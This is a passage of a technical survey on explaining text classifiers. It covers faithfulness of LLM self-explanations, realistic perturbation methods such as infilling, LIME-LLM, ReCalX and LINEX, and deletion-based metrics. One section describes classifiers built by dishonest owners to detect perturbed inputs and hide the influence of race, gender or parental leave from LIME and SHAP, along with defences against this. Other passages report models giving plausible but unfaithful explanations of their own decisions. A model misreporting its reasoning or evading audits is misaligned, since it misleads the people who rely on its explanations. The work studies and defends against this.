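Large language models can classify a text from a description of the task, and the user can then ask which words determined the label. This requires neither altered copies of the text nor access to the model's weights. But users can easily mistake a fluent answer for a report of what happened inside the model. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) objects that producing the explanation is just another run of the model. The model may give a good reason for the label even if that reason played no part in choosing it.

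The order of the prediction and the explanation also matters. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes explaining a prediction already made from explaining first and predicting from that explanation. Explaining first resembles a rationale model, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends only on the explanation, because the model can still see the whole text when it decides. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse, so the model may make a different decision than it would have made without being asked to explain.

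Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka ran the most direct test of word-list explanations in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model, to classify texts and name the most important word in each. They then replaced that word with a marker and asked for the classification again in a new session. The label changed in only 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and task.

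Most predictions don't depend on any single word, so that result is less bad than it sounds. When Doi and colleagues removed each word in turn from tweets classified by sentiment, even the word with the greatest effect changed the label in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Without training, the models picked a word that changed the label in 12% and 13% of cases, somewhat less than half of those where such a word existed.

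After learning from 50,000 examples of the most influential word, the models named a word whose removal changed the label in 20% to 46% of cases. Training raised this rate in five of the six combinations of model and task and lowered it in one. The training also made the models better at rewriting a sentence so that their own label would change. However, the training examples came from removing words and observing the output, so a dishonest owner could falsify them in the same way as PLEX's labels.

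The deletion test also does not detect explanations that mention too much. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separates two errors. An explanation makes an omission when it fails to mention information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when it mentions information that did not. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) covers both by inserting a word into each text, recording whether it changes the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it, and correlating the two. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the prediction, and the model mentions 15 of those and 10 of the other 80. The omission rate is 25%, the false-attribution rate is 12.5%, and the correlation is about 0.58. A model that mentioned every word would have no omissions, but its false-attribution rate would be 100%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains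 a model by rewarding it for mentioning the inserted word if and only if the word changed the prediction.

Inserting random words again produces unnatural text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other real cases. They turned rows from seven tabular datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, into short descriptions. For each one, they found similar descriptions from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the similar case, with and without its explanation of the original one. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

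$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}} .$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the tested model also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that external explanation methods cannot replicate. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it compared language models only with each other, not with methods that read the weights.

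Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. But the misleading explanations showed no general pattern of hiding social bias. In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the person's education changed, while changes of sex, race or age made almost no difference.

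These are the most encouraging results for self-explanations so far, but the explanations are free-form reasons for decisions about short, structured profiles. The results do not show that a model can list the words that determined its classification of a long review, and the Tulu-2 results are too old to answer this question for current models. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) examines text classification, but it compares the explanations with evidence from simple linear classifiers, which may rely on different words than the language model does.

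A user who needs to trust one particular explanation can instead ask the model to rewrite the text so that its own answer would change. For "not good film", the model might offer "very good film". *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these rewrites can be highly faithful but need checking one by one. Each check takes one extra run of the model, on a text that someone could really have written.

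## The case for keeping perturbation and making it realistic

An applicant rejected by a screening model mainly wants to know what would have led to a different decision. The most direct way to find out is to change the application and run the model again. Methods that leave the text unchanged don't run this test. A gradient describes changes too small to turn one word into another, attention weights describe where information went, and a trained explainer relies on what it learned from other texts. Defenders of perturbation therefore want to keep the test and fix how LIME and SHAP carry it out. They blame alterations that turn sentences into fragments, and would instead use altered texts that someone could have written.

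Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argue for keeping perturbation but making the perturbed text realistic. They imagine a sentiment classifier that treats anything ungrammatical as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar, so "a" can look as important as "masterpiece". Deleting words from a negative review changes nothing, so no word seems to matter. The scores then depend on how the classifier treats ungrammatical text instead of what the words mean. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" would show what the word itself contributes. They use the same argument against gradients, which also depend on how the classifier treats inputs that correspond to no text.

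Realistic copies would also make it harder for a dishonest owner to manipulate explanations, because the owner's model has to detect altered texts before it can give false answers to them.

Realistic perturbations don't solve saturation, though. In the review with both "excellent" and "superb", replacing only one still doesn't change the prediction. Seeing their effect requires changing both words at once, and a long text has far too many combinations to try.

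### Filling the gap with a language model

The simplest repair is to replace a word instead of deleting it. BERT learned language partly by guessing hidden words from the words on either side, so it can suggest replacements that fit. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, score each word as follows:

1. Hide the word and have BERT give a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
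2. Put each candidate with a probability above 0.00001 into the gap, and run the classifier on the resulting text.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, giving likelier candidates more weight.
4. Compare this average with the output for the original text.

Harbecke and Alt use almost the same procedure, but draw 100 replacements at random according to BERT's probabilities. Their score for word $i$ is

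$$r_i=f(x)-\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{i\to w}),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the category, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with a gap at position $i$, and $x_{i\to w}$ is the text with $w$ in the gap. Kim and colleagues take the difference between log odds instead of probabilities, which makes changes near 0 and 1 count for more.

In one example, a classifier rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which stands for nothing, lowered this to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. "Not" gave 0.457, but BERT considered "not" unlikely there, so it had little effect on the average across replacements. The comma contributes almost nothing to the rating, and the padding token exaggerated its importance.

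The same thing happened across 500 film reviews. Words that human annotators had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.175 with the padding token and 0.053 with BERT's replacements. BERT's replacements also did best, though narrowly, in a variant of the deletion test that replaces the top-ranked words instead of removing them. The area under the curve of falling probability, where lower is better, was 0.497 for BERT's replacements, 0.517 for a token that stands for unknown words, and 0.528 for the padding token. The test also used BERT's suggestions to replace words, which probably favoured the method that did the same.

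Harbecke and Alt measured how much realistic replacements change an explanation. The correlation between their scores and those from deleting words was 0.52 on film reviews, 0.60 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Correlations between their scores and those from integrated gradients were even lower, between 0.15 and 0.35. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of alteration, but we can't tell from these correlations which scores are right. Harbecke and Alt say that there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

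Their most instructive example is a review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" hardly affects the prediction, since the rest is still negative. Their method gives the word a high score because replacing it with "warm", "nice" or "beautiful" makes the classifier almost certain that the review is positive. The most frequent replacements account for 43 of the 100 draws. The prediction stayed negative in 24 of those, with words such as "familiar", "cold" and "old", but the average probability of "negative" across the 43 fell from almost 1 to about 0.55.

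Infilling therefore revealed an influence that deletion had missed. But fluent copies can still be off-distribution. Few reviewers would call a film "beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending", and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can write grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

### When the replacement restores the meaning

BERT chooses replacements that fit the context, and the best fit is often a synonym of the hidden word or the hidden word itself. An important word can then get a low score.

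Suppose the screening model rejects applications that mention parental leave in any wording, and one application contains the sentence "I worked as an assistant before my parental leave". The model gives this application a rejection probability of 0.9, which would fall to 0.3 without the reference to parental leave. To score "parental", the method hides the word and uses BERT to predict what could come before "leave". These figures are invented, but BERT's suggestions are plausible.

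| Replacement | BERT's probability | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| maternity | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| parental | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| paternity | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| sick | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| annual | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The average probability of rejection is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$, so "parental" gets a score of 0.12. Deleting the word would have given it 0.6.

"Leave" scores even lower. If BERT gives a word a probability of $q$ in its own position, that part of the average equals the original output and cancels out, so Harbecke and Alt's score can't be higher than $1-q$. If BERT gives "leave" a probability of 0.95 after "parental", the word's score is at most 0.05. If the rejection probability is 0.3 for all other candidates, the score is 0.03.

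Now suppose that "assistant" has a small effect, and that almost every likely replacement, such as "engineer" or "accountant", lowers the probability of rejection to 0.75. "Assistant" then gets the highest score, 0.15. An auditor would conclude that the model relies mainly on job titles, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

The low scores don't answer the applicant's question, because they give no hint that rewriting the phrase would change the decision. A defender could still argue that the scores are correct. Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model, which is a coherent definition, and "leave" adds very little after "parental".

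One partial remedy, also proposed by Harbecke and Alt, is to report the standard deviation of the classifier's output across the replacements. In the example, this is 0.24 for "parental", 0.13 for "leave" and close to 0 for "assistant", which puts the words in a much more useful order. However, the standard deviation measures how sensitive the model is to changes in that position, regardless of which word the applicant wrote there, so it can't show whether that word counted for or against them.

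The other remedy is to hide the whole phrase. BERT might then fill the gap with "current job" or "last promotion", and the effect of parental leave would reappear. Kim and colleagues give a formula for hiding several words at once, but someone has to decide which words to group. That is easy for "parental leave" and much harder when two distant sentences give the same information.

### LIME-LLM

A large language model can follow instructions about what to write in the gaps, so it can be told not to restore the meaning. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use this to replace the random deletions in LIME. Earlier work had a language model paraphrase the whole text, and they object that a paraphrase changes wording, syntax and tone together, so a linear fit can't tell which change mattered. LIME-LLM keeps most of the text fixed:

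1. Choose a different set of words to hide for each of 20 altered copies.
2. Ask the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to fill the gaps and leave all other words exactly as they are.
3. For ten copies, ask for replacements that preserve the predicted category (neutral infill). For the other ten, ask for replacements that push the text towards a different category (boundary infill), and forbid synonyms of the important hidden words.
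4. Run the classifier on the 20 copies, and fit a weighted linear function as in LIME. The weights depend on how similar each copy is to the original in its words and its meaning.

The ban on synonyms deals directly with the problem in the "parental leave" example. Mihaila and colleagues call this problem the infilling trap. In their example, a language model replaces "terrible" with "poor" when it should have written "great".

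But the ban works only if someone already knows which words are important. For boundary infill, LIME-LLM prioritizes hiding words that seem important beforehand, such as strong sentiment words. The category is supposed to change in these copies, so the fit tends to give those words high scores. A word that nobody suspects, such as "Posting" in the classifier of newsgroup posts, is less likely to be hidden in these copies. With only 20 copies, the fit also can't determine a separate score for each word in a 25-word text without the penalty on complexity.

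Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They compared the method's word scores with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The first number in each cell is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the PR-AUC, which penalises unmarked words near the top of the ranking more heavily than the ROC-AUC does.

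| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrase) | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

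LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three tasks, but integrated gradients has the better PR-AUC on two of them. On film reviews, LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients in ROC-AUC is very small for 50 texts.

The main claim, a 34% to 135% improvement over LIME, is less convincing. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor result on ungrammatical sentences to broken text providing no signal, but a method with no signal should score about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255. This means LIME consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.745, better than any method in the table. On the hateful posts, the reversed ranking would also have scored best, at 0.664. Something systematic, perhaps the treatment of positive and negative scores, must have caused this. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, but the default for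 text is 0.25.

The comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, even though Mihaila and colleagues describe the results as gains in fidelity. The human annotations may also not be fully independent of language models. According to the main text, two people independently labelled the test texts for SST-2 and CoLA, but according to an appendix, they verified reasons that a language model had generated. Such annotations would favour a method that relies on a language model to estimate which words matter.

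### The cost of realistic copies

Making realistic copies requires a second model and sometimes many more runs of the classifier. The published settings imply the following for a 20-word text with one token per word.

| Method | Runs of the classifier | Work for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | None |
| Kim and colleagues, candidates above 0.00001 | About 15,800 | 20 runs of BERT |
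| Kim and colleagues, candidates above 0.001 | About 660 | 20 runs of BERT |
| Harbecke and Alt, 100 draws per word | Up to 2,000 | 20 runs of BERT |
| LIME-LLM | 20 | One request to a large model |

The stricter threshold in the third row changes the scores little, since they have a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full vocabulary. The number of runs still grows with each word, and hiding words in pairs would multiply it again. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024), which applies the method of Kim and colleagues during training, says that scoring each relevant word separately is impractical for longer texts. It replaces all the relevant words together, which takes less computation but gives only one score for the whole group.

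LIME-LLM shifts the computational burden to the language model. An explanation took about 23 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a minute with Gemini 3 Flash. LLiMe, which is based on free paraphrase, took more than four minutes.

The more serious drawback is that the language model's own tendencies affect the explanation. With ordinary BERT, Kim and colleagues got scores of 0.256 for "film" and 0.631 for "movie" in positive reviews, although neither word expresses an opinion. When they trained BERT further on film reviews and kept the classifier the same, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

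Large language models bring further problems. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful posts, probably because safety filters stopped the model from paraphrasing them. A moderator would need explanations for exactly those posts. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews and from 0.626 to 0.550 on hateful posts, below integrated gradients on both. A dishonest owner could therefore also exploit the choice of language model.

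### Correcting the answers or the scores

Two other repairs accept unrealistic copies and try to limit the problems they cause. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct the classifier's outputs. A classifier is well calibrated if the probabilities it reports match how often it is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 0.9. The paper found classifiers that are reasonably calibrated on normal inputs but badly overconfident or underconfident on altered ones.

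Their method, ReCalX, groups altered inputs by the share of features altered, for example 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each group it finds a number $T$, called a temperature, and divides the classifier's logits $z_k$ by it:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence. ReCalX sets each temperature so that the probabilities best fit the correct labels of altered validation examples. LIME or SHAP then computes its scores from the corrected probabilities.

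Decker and colleagues support this with a theorem about how much a set of features $S$ improves the model's predictions on average:

$$v(S)=\text{baseline bias}+I(f_S;Y)-\mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's output when all features outside $S$ are altered, and $I(f_S;Y)$ is the information this output carries about the correct label $Y$. The first term is the error of the model's output when all features are altered. The last term is the calibration error, so a badly calibrated model makes useful features look less useful than they are.

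Their second theorem, about explanations of single predictions, is much weaker. With probability $1-\delta$, it bounds the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model by $2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max}+\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so this difference cannot exceed 4. At 95% confidence, the square root alone is about 4.9, so the bound guarantees nothing even when the calibration error is zero.

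The experiments are more persuasive. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ReCalX reduced the worst calibration error of four image classifiers by 80% to 97%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature fitted to unaltered inputs, sometimes increased this error. ReCalX also made the explanations less sensitive to tiny changes in the images. On a table of electricity data, the researchers removed the three features ranked highest in the explanations and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one, so ReCalX's ranking identified more useful features.

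These experiments covered tables and images. On text, ReCalX is limited because it can make a wrong answer less confident but can't correct it. Suppose a classifier wrongly rates every short fragment as negative, giving "positive" a logit of −2 relative to "negative", or a probability of 0.12. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 4 raises the probability to 0.38, but no temperature can raise it above 0.5.

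*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) proposed LINEX, which filters the scores instead. LINEX draws two random samples from the same altered copies that LIME uses, or from realistic ones. Each sample has its own linear function, and the explanation is the sum of the two. LINEX adjusts the functions in turn, choosing each one's coefficients so that the sum fits that function's sample as well as possible without any coefficient exceeding a limit $\gamma$ in size.

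Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, and the first sample alone would give "good" a score of +0.3 while the second would give it −0.2. The first function keeps raising its coefficient and the second keeps lowering its own, until they reach +1 and −1 and the sum is 0. Averaging the two scores would have given +0.05. If the samples would instead give +0.3 and +0.2, the first function again ends at +1, but the second stops at −0.8, where the sum is the +0.2 that its sample would give alone. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two samples when the features vary independently, a feature gets zero if its two scores have opposite signs and otherwise gets the score closer to zero.

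This caution suits someone who wants advice on what to change, because advice that reverses between similar cases is useless. However, the explanation may omit a word whose effect depends on its context, such as "good" after "not".

LINEX was better than its competitors in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, its advantage was mainly consistency. With realistic copies, the correlation between its scores and the features typical of each category rose from 0.909 to 0.953. But the average gap between the explanation's prediction and the classifier's grew from 0.029 to 0.053, so the explanations described the classifier less accurately. With random alterations, LINEX's gap was 0.069 and LIME's was 0.079, a difference well within the margin of error.

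### Repairs tested against dishonest models

Infilling, LIME-LLM, ReCalX and LINEX all aim to better explain models that weren't built to mislead, and their developers tested only the quality of the explanations. There is little reason to expect ReCalX or LINEX to expose a deceptive model. If "parental leave" has no effect on the screening model's output in any altered copy, ReCalX's rescaling of the outputs won't restore the phrase's effect, and both of LINEX's samples will agree on the false scores.

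Three other studies did test repairs against models that give harmless answers to altered inputs. All three used tables of personal attributes, not text.

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares classifiers built to deceive explanation methods to cars that run cleanly only during an emissions test. SHAP normally fills in missing features without regard to the others, so it may combine a large house with the price of a small one, and a deceptive classifier can detect the mismatch. To make perturbed inputs look more like real data, the paper replaces this step and LIME's random noise with generators that learn which values occur together.

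Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators on data about reoffending, credit and crime, where the model's owner wanted to hide the influence of race or gender. They also let the owner use the same generators to train the part of the model that detects altered inputs. This makes the test much more demanding, and a real owner could do the same. They report that better sampling made both LIME and SHAP harder to deceive. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values but fills the gaps with values from real cases, was already the most robust.

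For text, a language model could replace the generator, but the result might not hold. A generator can learn the structure of a seven-column table from a few thousand rows, while a language model's writing may differ from real applicants' writing in many small ways that a detector could learn.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, leave the altered inputs alone and look for suspicious answers. Their auditor can see only the model's final decisions, not its probabilities, and proceeds as follows:

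1. Collect real cases independently of the owner, and record the model's decision on each.
2. For each altered copy, find the most similar real cases and compare their decisions with the model's decision on the copy. The more they disagree, the more suspicious the answer.
3. Compare the suspicion scores of altered copies with those of real cases. If the altered copies look clearly more suspicious, conclude that the model is probably treating them differently (CAD-Detect).
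4. Filter out the suspicious answers before computing the explanation (CAD-Defend).

Carmichael and Scheirer report that, with both LIME and SHAP, this approach detected dishonest models and revealed the features their owners had tried to hide. Unlike better sampling, it also gives the auditor evidence of deception, which may matter more to a regulator than a corrected explanation.

The method would be harder to use on text. Even an honest classifier may behave strangely on sentences with half their words missing, and the auditor could mistake this for fraud. Removing "parental leave" may change an honest model's decision even though the edited copy still closely resembles applications that the model rejected. The method would then flag the most informative result as suspicious. Combining the method with realistic copies might reduce the first problem, but not the second.

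The weakest of the three defences is SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) developed it after noticing that the two methods fail differently. On data about reoffending, LIME resisted deception until the model could detect altered inputs fairly accurately, with an F1 score of about 0.75, and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually. SHLIME stayed reliable up to about 0.75 and then declined gradually.

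The test favoured SHLIME because the detectors had been built for LIME or SHAP separately. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a detector for the combination, though an informed owner would. If the deception makes either method give a feature a score of exactly zero, the product of the two scores is zero too.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values also loses their signs. Chauhan and colleagues justify multiplying by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative. In "not good film", LIME gives "not" about −0.45 and SHAP gives it −0.4, so SHLIME would give it +0.18, and "not" would appear as the main reason to call the review positive.

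## How much faithfulness is lost without perturbation

Supporters of perturbation think explanations are less faithful when the text is left unaltered, while critics think they are less faithful when they rely on altered texts. Both sides usually appeal to the deletion test, which itself perturbs the text.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual formulas for the deletion test come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted category, $r$ the words that the explanation ranks highest, and $x\setminus r$ the text without them. Then

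$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r).$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate a more faithful explanation. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident with only the words the explanation selects than with the whole text.

Both values depend on how many words count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove one word at a time until none of the $N$ words is left, and average all the drops:

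$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_{1:i})\bigr],$$

where $r_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ words removed. For comprehensiveness they start with the highest-ranked word. For sufficiency they start with the lowest-ranked word, so a low average means that the classifier could do without the words at the bottom of the list.

We can calculate both by hand for the short review "not good film", which the classifier labels negative with a probability of 0.8. The scores below are for "negative", so their signs are the reverse of those for "positive".

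| Method | not | good | film | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time; gradient times input | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values; integrated gradients | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The Shapley values have better comprehensiveness, while LIME has better sufficiency. All the methods rank "not" first and differ only in whether "good" or "film" comes next. Removing "not" and then "film" leaves "good", which the classifier scores as clearly positive, so the probability of "negative" stays low for longer. In the sufficiency test, LIME's ranking means that "film" is removed first, which is ideal because the probability doesn't change. But LIME ranks "film" last only because it wrongly gives the word a negative score. With the correct score of zero, "film" would rank above "good", and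 LIME would get the same results as the Shapley values.

### Why the test favours methods that delete words

Single deletion scores each word by deleting it and recording the drop in probability. A one-word deletion test does the same calculation for the top-ranked word, so no other method can beat single deletion on this test, however the classifier works. In the example, every method in the table ranks "not" first, so they all tie for the best possible result. If researchers instead compare each method's whole ranking with these drops, single deletion gets a rank correlation of 1 by definition, and the Shapley values get 0.5.

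The guarantee holds only when the test removes a single word. When the test removes several words in turn, single deletion can score worse than other methods, as it does on comprehensiveness in the table. But methods that perturb the text still have an advantage if they alter it the same way the test does. In Edin and colleagues' experiments, the test replaced words with a mask token, as did LIME, KernelSHAP and single deletion when computing their scores. Edin and colleagues report the objection that such tests may measure how similar two methods are rather than how faithful either one is.

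Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, evaluated search methods that optimise the test score directly. The simplest picks random sets of words, runs the classifier on each and keeps the set with the best score. When every method was allowed 1,000 passes through the model, a typical number, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more systematic version, Parallel Local Search, starts ten searches from random sets and accepts a change only if it improves the score. It was the only method that consistently beat random search.

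Hase and colleagues see this as a reason to use search methods, provided that the classifier has learned to handle shortened texts. That is reasonable for a user who only wants to know which words the prediction depends on when others are removed, because the search tests this directly. But a high test score is then not independent evidence that the explanation also describes how the classifier processed the full text.

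Despite this, the test may still be worth keeping. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures by how reliably they preferred relatively faithful explanations to random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and also needed fewer runs of the model. Telling an explanation from a random one is a weak requirement, though, and a measure that meets it can still rank two serious methods in the wrong order.

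### What a prediction on a fragment means

The deletion test also has the problem of off-distribution text. A common objection, which Hase and colleagues trace to Hooker and colleagues, is that performance may drop because the altered text is strange, not because information is missing. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, since there is no doubt that deleting the words changed the prediction.

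Their own objection to perturbation is that its scores can depend on more than what the model learned from its training data, which is what people expect an explanation to reflect. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The altered text is always a lone mask token, which never occurred in training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the random initial weights and other training settings. Suppose two copies of the classifier both give "fine" a 0.6 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7. Subtracting the mask token's probability from 0.6 gives "fine" a score of +0.3 in the first copy and −0.1 in the second, a difference that nothing in the training data explains. Deletion tests have the same problem, because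 they also subtract the output for an altered text.

GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with the token that marks the end of a text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores then came out similar, although comprehensiveness removes the most important words first and sufficiency removes the least important first. They suspect that an end marker in the middle of a sentence quickly disrupts the model, whichever word it replaces.

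The way words are removed also affects BERT's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the missing tokens or replaced them with a mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the outputs was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is weak evidence against the realistic replacements that defenders of perturbation recommend, because accuracy is a poor measure of realism here. When a language model fills in half a review, the result may be natural but express the opposite opinion, and a classifier that labels the new text correctly is then counted as wrong.

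### Training for the test

Hase and colleagues propose to make fragments familiar to the classifier. Their counterfactual training works as follows:

1. For each training text, make a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
2. Give the copy the same label as the original.
3. Train on both.

Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. A copy of "not good film" with "not" removed might still carry the label "negative", but most training texts containing "good film" will be positive. The classifier therefore learns roughly how likely each category is given the remaining words, which is close to how Lundberg and Lee defined a missing feature for SHAP.

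Explanations usually scored worse on these classifiers. For random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that the ordinary scores were too favorable, because it is easier to push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 with texts it was not trained to handle.

Other researchers train a new model instead of changing how the original is trained. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what remains. If accuracy falls, those features carried information that the new model could not get from the remaining ones. EVAL-X trains a separate model on altered inputs and uses it to judge the explanations. Hase and colleagues object that ROAR can only judge large sets of explanations together, and that EVAL-X may not reflect the model that made the decisions. Their own remedy suits a developer who is about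 to train a classifier, but an auditor who applied it to a finished classifier would also be testing a different model.

### Comparing scores between classifiers

A perfect explanation can score badly if the classifier spreads its decision over many words. Edin and colleagues show this with two weighted sums of four inputs, where every input equals 1. The coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first sum, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. These coefficients are the exact contributions of the inputs, yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first sum and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mainly on one input.

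They therefore search for the orders of removal that give the highest and lowest possible averages for each text and classifier, and rescale the score between these limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

For "not good film", the lowest and highest possible comprehensiveness scores are 0.17 and 0.57. Rescaled between these limits, LIME's score of 0.43 becomes 0.67, and the Shapley values' score becomes 1, the best possible. Longer texts have too many orders to try them all, so the search keeps only the most promising ones at each step. This took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor.

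Earlier normalisations used the output for an empty text as the reference. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) rescales sufficiency this way, and *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) divides comprehensiveness by its value when all tokens are removed. This takes little computation but fails when words have opposite effects on the prediction. Removing every word of "not good film" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.3, whereas removing only "not" lowers it by 0.7. The normalised comprehensiveness of "not" would be 2.3, although the maximum should be 1.

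Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed which method was best on a given classifier. The rank correlations between methods' scores before and after normalising were 0.81 to 0.99. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared unnormalised scores across classifiers.

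### Scores on transformer classifiers

The next table combines results from DeYoung and colleagues, who added a small recurrent network to BERT, and Hase and colleagues, who used BERT alone. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, in percentage points. The two studies average over slightly different shares of the text, so only values in the same row are comparable. Anchors, a perturbation method, looks for a few words that almost always produce the same prediction when the rest of the text varies. The task in SNLI and e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and CoS-E contains common-sense questions.

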